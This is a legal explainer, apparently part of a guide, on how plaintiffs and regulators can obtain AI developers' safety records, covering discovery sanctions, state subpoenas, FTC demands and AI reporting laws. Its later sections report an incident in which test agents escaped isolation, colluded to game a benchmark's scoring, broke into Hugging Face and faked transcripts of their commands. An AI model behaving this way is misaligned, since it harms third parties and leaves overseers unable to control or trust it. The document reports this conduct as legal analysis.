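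He knew firsthand how he and Musk communicated. But he inferred that Musk chose the settings to avoid preserving messages, and he now works for OpenAI, so a judge would have reason to test that inference before finding intent.

The dates are another weakness. OpenAI argued that the duty to preserve began on June 10, 2024, when Apple announced the ChatGPT deal and Musk threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies. But Musk was threatening a ban, and he did not publicly promise "immediate legal action" until August 2025, after the finance chief had left. OpenAI's better argument is that a plaintiff chooses when to sue and so expects the case before anyone else does. It also argued that the older lawsuit created a separate duty to preserve, which raises the same problem as the August threat against the family's developer.

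OpenAI had tried to settle the facts with requests for admission, which are written statements that the other side must admit or deny under Rule 36. It asked X and xAI to admit that executives and employees had used disappearing messages to discuss matters relevant to the case. The companies first objected, then denied it, saying they were not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI argued that nobody can be currently aware of a message that has disappeared. It cited a 2021 decision by a federal court in Texas that a party cannot deny a statement on the ground that it does not know whether the statement is true.

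The motion asked the court to:

- treat those two statements as admitted
- order X, xAI and their executives to stop using disappearing messages for business, and to certify that they had stopped
- allow quick discovery into what was lost, with a neutral forensic inspector and a special master to settle disputes
- consider harsher sanctions once those facts were in

This order made sense because OpenAI could not yet prove what the messages contained. But its legal argument relied partly on the court's inherent power to punish abuse, and the 2015 committee wrote that Rule 37(e) rules out using that power to decide when such measures apply to lost electronic information. To get a presumption against xAI, OpenAI would need to prove intent under the rule. The best precedent it cited was *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2020), in which a California federal judge ended the case by ruling against a self-driving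 car company that had let its software keep deleting old emails after an injunction, then moved its staff to a disappearing-message app.

A few days after OpenAI filed, 9to5Mac reported that the court had not ruled. Magistrate Judge Ray's May 13 order decided motions from April and does not mention the one from February. X and xAI told him they were still producing XChats and text messages, and he gave them until June 3 to finish, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas. District Judge Pittman later refused to pause that order, 9to5Mac reported.

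MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026) quotes OpenAI's count as of May 29: ten emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges, and none of his Signal or XChat messages. *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) reported that X and xAI had resolved their claims against Apple by September 14, while the case against OpenAI continued. None of these accounts mentions a finding that xAI destroyed evidence, so the accusation remains unproved.

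The family can use OpenAI's method at little cost. It could ask the developer to admit that, after October 9, 2025, employees discussed the user's death in messages set to delete themselves. If the developer admits this, the family could seek relief under Rule 37(e). If the developer answers evasively, the family could show the judge that answer.

### When the developer disobeys an order

Now suppose the judge orders the developer to produce all 14 runs of Harbor within 14 days. It produces 11 and does not explain where the other three are. The family can ask for sanctions under Rule 37(b)(2). The US Court of International Trade's *Rule 37. Failure to Make Disclosures or to Cooperate in Discovery; Sanctions* has the same list of possible orders:

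| Order | What it could mean for the developer |
|---|---|
| Take facts as established | The jury must accept that the developer knew of the weakness by a certain date |
| Bar a defense or evidence | The developer cannot argue that Harbor showed the model to be safe |
| Strike pleadings | The judge removes a defense from the developer's answer to the complaint |
| Pause the case | The case waits until the developer obeys, which mostly hurts the family |
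| Dismiss the case | Nothing, because this punishes a disobedient plaintiff |
| Default judgment | The developer loses without a trial on whether it is liable |
| Contempt | The judge can fine the developer until it obeys |

The judge must also make the developer, its lawyer or both pay the expenses that the disobedience caused, on top of those for the original motion. The same exceptions apply when the position was justified or an award would be unjust.

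Rule 37(b) normally requires an earlier order because a party is allowed to object to a request, even if a judge later disagrees. Until a judge orders it to produce the conversations, the developer may honestly believe that it doesn't have to.

A judge can sanction a few failures even when the party hasn't disobeyed an order. Under Rule 37(d), a party that skips its own deposition or sends no response to a request can face most of the same sanctions. Under Rule 37(c)(1), a party that fails to disclose or update information as the rules require ordinarily can't use it later. A developer that first discloses three good Harbor runs the week before trial might therefore be unable to show them to the jury.

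#### Limits on the severest orders

In *Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinee* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's order treating jurisdiction over foreign insurers as established because they had repeatedly failed to produce documents about their contacts with Pennsylvania. The Court reasoned that a party's refusal to produce evidence on a point supports the presumption that it has no good answer to it. But such a sanction must be just and must relate to the claim that the missing evidence concerned.

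If the developer withholds three runs of Harbor, a judge can fairly treat as proved that the developer knew about the weakness Harbor tested. An order treating as proved that Model X caused the death would be much harder to justify, because the missing runs involved simulated users. The family would still have to prove causation.

To be sanctioned for disobeying an order, a party must also have been able to obey it. In *Societe Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of a Swiss company's suit because Swiss law had prevented the company from producing bank records and it had made real efforts to get them. If software destroyed the three runs before the judge ordered anything, the family should rely on Rule 37(e) instead. In the Ninth Circuit, a judge must find willfulness, bad faith or fault before dismissing a case or entering a default, and must consider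 whether a milder sanction would work, so most judges will start by ordering payment of expenses and setting a new deadline.

#### Contempt and the order to Sutskever

Contempt requires an order that leaves no fair doubt about what it demands. On October 29, 2025, Judge Hixson refused to let Musk begin contempt proceedings against Ilya Sutskever (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt Bid, For Now*). Magistrate judges generally cannot punish this kind of contempt themselves and instead send the facts to the district judge, which Musk's lawyers had asked Hixson to do.

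Besides the Brockman memo, their complaint covered Sutskever's refusal to answer questions about his financial stake in OpenAI. The judge had ordered him to sit for a second deposition. Musk's side said the stake was relevant because Sutskever could lose money if Musk won. According to Calcalist, Sutskever called the contempt motion "manufactured" and said the discovery order violated his right to financial privacy. None of this affected the result, because the order had set no firm deadline for him to miss.

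On November 3, two days before Sutskever's new deadline, a federal judge criticized him for continuing to fight the order while the courts were working unpaid (Koenig, 2025, *'Exercise More Restraint,' Judge Tells OpenAI Co-Founder*).

Vague wording in an order can cause as much trouble as a missing deadline. In 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs in the copyright litigation four deposition transcripts from Musk's case. OpenAI argued that the order did not cover the exhibits used in those depositions. In a handwritten order, the judge gave OpenAI until 5 p.m. the next day to produce them or face sanctions of $100 a day (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang rebukes OpenAI for failing to produce the exhibits*, 2026). The family's proposed order should list the run numbers, the files for each run, the format, the date and the hour.

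### Sanctions in California

California's general rules on discovery sanctions are in sections 2023.010 to 2023.050 of the Code of Civil Procedure. Section 2023.010 lists misuses of discovery, including evasive responses, groundless objections and disobeying an order. Section 2023.030 allows a judge to impose monetary sanctions, treat facts as established, exclude evidence, hold someone in contempt, or impose "terminating" sanctions such as striking pleadings or entering a default. Section 2023.040 requires a party seeking sanctions to identify every person it wants sanctioned and the type of sanction it wants.

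As in federal court, a sanction harsher than a monetary one normally requires an earlier order. Section 2031.310 allows these harsher sanctions when a party disobeys an order to give a further response. California appellate courts have made exceptions where misconduct was especially serious or an order would have been pointless, for example because the evidence no longer existed. In *Doppes v. Bentley Motors* (2009), a dispute over a car with a bad smell, Bentley disobeyed one discovery order after another. The trial judge told the jury about some of these violations but refused to enter a default, and the Court of Appeal held that he should have entered one.

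Section 2023.030 also protects a party that loses electronic information through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems, except in exceptional circumstances. The federal rule had similar wording until 2015. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a school's system had recorded over video connected with an alleged sexual assault. The Court of Appeal held that the protection ends once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, meaning probable or likely, not just possible. The family's November 3 letter would easily meet that standard for the deleted model version.

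California law may be more favorable to the family on what jurors can infer from missing evidence. Under section 413 of the Evidence Code, jurors may consider a party's willful suppression of evidence when deciding what to infer against it. State law doesn't set out the five steps of Rule 37(e), but a developer that merely forgot to turn off its deletion software could argue that it suppressed nothing willfully.

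#### City of Los Angeles v. PricewaterhouseCoopers

Until 2024, it was unclear whether a California judge could punish a pattern of misconduct that no single section of the state's discovery law covered. Los Angeles had sued the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers over a faulty billing system for its water and power customers. The firm found that lawyers working for the city had helped arrange a friendly lawsuit against the city by one of those customers, and that the city had used discovery tactics to hide it. The trial judge ordered the city to pay about $2.5 million.

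The Court of Appeal held that sections 2023.010 and 2023.030 did not by themselves let the judge award money for misconduct. The Supreme Court of California disagreed in August 2024. It held that a judge must follow a specific section where one covers the misconduct, but can use these two general sections to award money for abuses that the specific ones don't adequately address.

This would help the family if the developer's evasions, such as vague answers and unprepared witnesses, were spread across many requests and none looked very bad on its own. Because the case concerned money, it is weaker support for a default or for taking facts as established without an earlier order.

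The fixed penalties are small. Under section 2023.050, a judge must add a $1,000 penalty if a party did not respond in good faith to a document request, produced the documents only within seven days of the hearing, or failed to confer, unless the party had substantial justification or the penalty would be unjust. The ordinary fine for contempt is at most $1,000 per violation, though a judge can also jail a person for up to five days.

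### Whether fines matter to a large developer

Suppose the developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $38,000 a minute. The family's lawyers spend $150,000 on the sanctions motion. If the family wins at trial, the jury will award $50 million, including punitive damages. The family's chance of winning is 40 percent without proof that the developer knew about the weakness and 80 percent with it, so the proof adds $20 million to the damages the developer can expect to pay.

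| Order | Cost to the developer | Time to take in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100 a day for 90 days | $9,000 | 14 seconds |
| The family's fees | $150,000 | 4 minutes |
| $10,000 a day for 90 days | $900,000 | 24 minutes |
| Knowledge taken as proved | About $20 million | 9 hours |

None of these sums is large relative to the company's revenue, but a more useful comparison is with what the company gains by withholding the runs. If the runs would prove that it knew, withholding them saves it $20 million on average. The fees and the larger fine total $1.05 million, so a company that cared only about the money in this case would pay them and withhold the runs.

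An order that treats the developer's knowledge as proved removes the developer's gain from withholding the runs, because the family's chance of winning rises to 80 percent whether or not the developer hands them over. That makes the order a much better sanction for the family to request than a bigger fine. It is also easier to defend on appeal than a default judgment, because the jury still decides whether the model was defective, whether it caused the death and what damages to award.

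The calculation leaves out several reasons to comply. A judge can raise a daily fine until it is large enough to matter to the company, lawyers fear for their licenses, and few executives want news coverage of a contempt finding against their company. A default judgment would cost more than any order in the table. Still, a judge who starts at $100 a day and doubles the fine every week would take about two months to reach $25,000 a day.

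Another limit on fee awards is that a judge using inherent power can award only the fees that the misconduct caused. In *Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co. v. Haeger* (2017), a family had sued over a motorhome crash that they blamed on a tire. They asked for Goodyear's test results for years, then gave up their trial and settled without getting all of them. Their lawyer later learned from a news article that in another case Goodyear had disclosed tests showing that the tire got unusually hot at highway speeds. The trial judge awarded the family $2.7 million, roughly what they had spent on lawyers since Goodyear's first dishonest response. The Supreme Court reversed because the award was not limited to fees caused by the misconduct.

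### What recovered data did in Benavides v. Tesla

Missing evidence sometimes turns up, and it can help a plaintiff more than a sanction would. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped.

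Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file of video and other data, then deleted its own copy. The plaintiffs asked for the file, and Tesla said for years that it could not find it. A hacker they hired recovered the data from a copy of the car's computer and found signs that the upload had reached Tesla. Tesla then found the file on its own servers. It said it had made mistakes but had not hidden anything on purpose.

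At the federal trial in Miami in 2025, the plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car had detected the obstacles ahead and done nothing to avoid them. On August 1, the jury found Tesla one-third responsible. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The recovered file does not fully explain the verdict, because jurors also heard about Tesla's marketing of Autopilot and its decision to let drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for. But without the file, the two sides' experts would have had to argue over what the car had detected, and Tesla could have said that nobody knew.

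The family's expert should look for traces of a record as well as the record itself. If the developer cannot find three runs of Harbor, the experiment tracker may still list their run numbers, the grading company's server may show when the conversations arrived, and a bill for computing time may show that someone ran the model that night. For record C, the user's phone might hold a copy of the conversations that the developer's software deleted.

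## Government powers that obtain safety records without a private lawsuit

The family can demand records A, B and C only while its lawsuit is pending. Attorneys general and federal agencies can demand similar records without suing anyone. Some laws also require developers to write reports even if no one requests them.

### How a private case can end before production

Besides dismissal, the family faces the risk of arbitration. Many chatbots' terms of service require disputes to go to a private arbitrator, who usually allows much less discovery than a judge. In California, parents who sue over their own loss can often stay in court because they never agreed to those terms. A claim brought for the dead user's estate is more likely to go to arbitration.

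Even a failed attempt to force arbitration can delay the family's case by months. In *Coinbase v. Bielski* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a federal trial court must pause a case while the company appeals a refusal to send it to arbitration. Since 2024, such an appeal has not automatically paused a case in California state court. Judges can also pause cases for other reasons, as happened in the coordinated ChatGPT cases.

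A case can also settle, as *Garcia v. Character Technologies* did in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. On January 7, 2026, a filing in her case disclosed "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims," as quoted by Dawn. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not public.

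It is unclear what the companies had produced by then. Federal rules keep discovery requests and responses out of the court file until someone uses them in the case, and neither news report mentions test results or training records. Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because Character.AI called them confidential trade secrets. If that was still true in January, her case settled before she received those messages, which are much more basic than record A.

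A private settlement does not bind the government, which can still demand the same files.

### Subpoenas from state attorneys general

An agency can begin an investigation without filing a lawsuit. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that it can do so merely because it suspects a violation or wants assurance that there isn't one. Its demand for records must be within its authority, reasonably definite and relevant to the investigation.

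California Government Code sections 11180 and following let the head of a state department, including the Attorney General, investigate possible violations of the laws that department enforces. The Attorney General can subpoena documents and witnesses and send written questions. If a developer refuses to comply with a subpoena, the Attorney General must ask a superior court judge to enforce it. Under *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the judge applies much the same test as in *Morton Salt*. The judge can hold the developer in contempt if it disobeys the resulting order.

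Section 11183 makes it a crime for officials to reveal private business information obtained this way, with exceptions that include testimony in court. The family therefore can't get a copy just by asking the Attorney General.

Most other states give their attorneys general a similar power under consumer protection laws. An attorney general who suspects an unfair or deceptive practice can usually issue what is often called a civil investigative demand. The recipient can generally ask a state judge to narrow or cancel it. Federal courts occasionally intervene too. In 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an order blocking a Texas demand to the watchdog group Media Matters, finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. State laws differ on confidentiality, but many let attorneys general share the material with other law enforcement agencies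 and use it in court.

Alabama sent OpenAI one of these subpoenas in August 2026, after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, some of them probably broader than a civil judge would allow a family to make. One is for all documents relating to the break-in or to the testing that led to it. Another is for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing.

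The instructions in Alabama's demand are also stricter than California's discovery rules. If a document no longer exists, they require OpenAI to identify who destroyed it, when, how and why. A California litigant would probably need a deposition to learn all of that. If OpenAI objects, Alabama may still need a court order to get the records.

Forty-two attorneys general sent OpenAI a subpoena in June 2026 that offers a closer parallel to Record B. It covered sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users), the treatment of minors and other subjects, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised to respond "constructively." Any documents it produces on sycophancy could include the kind of training memos the family wants.

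### Federal Trade Commission demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has two main ways to get company records.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order a company to file a special report, even if it does not suspect the company of anything. In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies measure, test and monitor harmful effects on children and teenagers before and after release. A recipient that had run Harbor would have had to consider whether its results belonged in the report.

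Unlike a request for production, an FTC 6(b) order can require a developer to write a new analysis, but outsiders may wait years to see anything. The FTC sent 6(b) orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. The FTC Act also restricts publication of trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so these reports tend to describe the industry as a whole.

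Agencies use civil investigative demands to investigate possible violations. On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands that were each more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The agency sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and it also planned to question executives and send demands to outside AI organizations. One of those may be METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, because Capelouto and Gold (2026) had named it as part of the investigation two weeks earlier in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*.

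Companies can petition the FTC to limit or cancel either kind of demand, usually within 20 days. If a company still refuses, the government has to go to federal court. FTC staff can use the records they receive in a case and share them with other agencies that promise confidentiality, but the records are exempt from public records requests. The law also provides a daily penalty for an overdue 6(b) report. Congress set it at $100 in 1914, and inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred dollars, which is too little to deter a large developer.

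### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to document and report certain dangers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same |
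| Developers with the fullest duties | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | California Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

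Under SB 53, a large developer must write, follow and publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of risks from using its models internally.

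If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the Attorney General can seek the civil penalties, so the family could not sue to collect them.

Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. This is one of the few fixed retention periods for AI safety documents, but it does not cover every test result. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have helped litigants more, because it required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended law follows California's approach instead.

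Neither law would help this family much. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A chatbot's dangerous conversations with one user would not ordinarily meet that definition. Model X also came out in June 2025, before either law took effect.

Since January 2026, a narrower California law, SB 243, has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to publish details of it. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Those reports could help a later plaintiff show what a company knew, but they will not contain reviews of individual accounts.

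#### Confidential reports

SB 53 exempts critical incident reports and summaries of internal risks from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized, combined information about incidents. The exemption limits what the government must release, but it does not make the developer's own copy privileged. If a report is relevant to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can request it from the developer, along with the drafts and test results behind it.

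New York's public records law likewise protects trade secrets in agency files, so a litigant there should also start with the developer's copy.

#### Federal preemption

Congress can preempt (override) state law. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed a proposal to preempt state AI laws through the annual defense bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the proposal out of the bill it passed that December. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute.

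Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* explains that the safety commitments developers made to the White House in fall 2026 are nonbinding. They do not preempt SB 53 or the RAISE Act. A developer claiming preemption should have to identify an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation that conflicts with the state duty. Even if the developer succeeded, the ordinary discovery rules would probably survive, including the family's right to request reports the developer had already written.

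### California v. OpenAI

California's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that an attorney general can move quickly and that a subpoena may produce little at first. The state served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30, 2026 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). It sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court 47 days later, on November 16.

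In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The state also objects that OpenAI answered its subpoenas only with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" describing selected incidents.

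Based on its investigation, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI left more than 50 of them undisclosed.

OpenAI disputes that it hides its problems. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and said it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General.

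The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, possibly because it is unclear whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. SB 53's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody has reported any injuries. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Both sides could make a case about whether the break-in meets those conditions.

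California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000. The total could be much higher if the judge counts misleading statements to the public as violations. In a 2022 case about pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson that were based on counting such statements.

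Now that the state has sued, it can also use ordinary discovery. If OpenAI responds evasively to the state's document requests, the Attorney General can file the same motion to compel as the family, with the same 45-day limit.

### What METR found and what discovery could add

Much of the Hugging Face story is already public because OpenAI let outsiders investigate it. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at the company. They reviewed about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

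The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can break into software, and some of their tasks were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate. They worked together on ways to cheat, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

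This is far more detail than most plaintiffs could get about a safety failure within two months. But OpenAI set the dates and could remove any nonpublic information from the report. METR stood by its findings but acknowledged that it had thought about how its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, a concern that a party with a court order would not have.

| What METR published | What discovery could add |
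|---|---|
| About 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning | The private report to OpenAI, which had over 100, and the full transcripts |
| The models involved, with some training details redacted | The training record of the main model, including what its training rewarded |
| Events from June 26 to July 13 | Earlier incidents in training, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
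| The agents' actions and stated reasons | Monitoring alerts, and messages showing which employees saw them |
| No assessment of OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes | Internal reviews of both, including any objections from staff |

Training records might be the most valuable addition. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a full investigation should look for the training runs that reinforced the misbehavior. METR's OpenAI investigation did not cover this.

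An expert would also need to check whether the transcripts are accurate. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents made it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. These were small and obvious fakes, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. A request for transcripts should therefore also cover server logs, which might show which commands ran.

Reading all this would be expensive. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI access, which OpenAI provided for free, and still had to rely on AI analysis that sometimes contained mistakes. A litigant might have to pay for similar help.

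Former employees could be useful witnesses. OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, Duball noted, and one of them had been the company's contact with METR. OpenAI has also sent incident notices to 100 outside organizations, which may have their own logs of what the agents did.

The family should not expect a judge to give it these records just because they concern AI safety. A hacking test has little to do with how Model X answered a suicidal user. A company suing over damage from the break-in could get the records much more easily.

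### Comparing the three routes

| | Private discovery | Investigative demand | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A lawsuit | A suspected violation; for a 6(b) order, not even that | A release, an incident or a fixed date |
| **Speed** | Usually 30 days for a response; months if disputed | Often weeks; months if a court must enforce it | 24 hours to 15 days for serious incidents |
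| **Scope** | Material relevant to the case, within limits on burden | Material relevant to the investigation | Only what the law lists, often in summary |
| **Secrecy** | The family's side sees it, perhaps under a protective order | Officials see it; the family usually doesn't | Some reports are public; incident reports are mostly confidential |
| **Sanction** | Costs, facts taken as proved, default or contempt | Usually contempt, after a court order | Civil penalties |
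| **Record A** | Full conversations and scores | The same, if the agency asks about self-harm | Probably nothing under SB 53 or the RAISE Act |
| **Record B** | Launch reviews, memos and test results | Similar files, if the agency asks about sycophancy | Probably nothing about the particular change |
| **Record C** | The flags and reviewer's notes | Possible, but one account may not be a priority | At most, yearly totals |

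The family can combine these routes by asking the developer for documents it has already given to a regulator. Some judges reject requests for everything a company gave the government, because an investigation may cover subjects that have nothing to do with the lawsuit. A narrower request would be safer:

> All documents the developer has produced to any state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission about self-harm testing of Model X, or about changes to its tone or tendency to agree with users.

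The developer would have trouble calling this burdensome, since it has already found, reviewed and copied the files.
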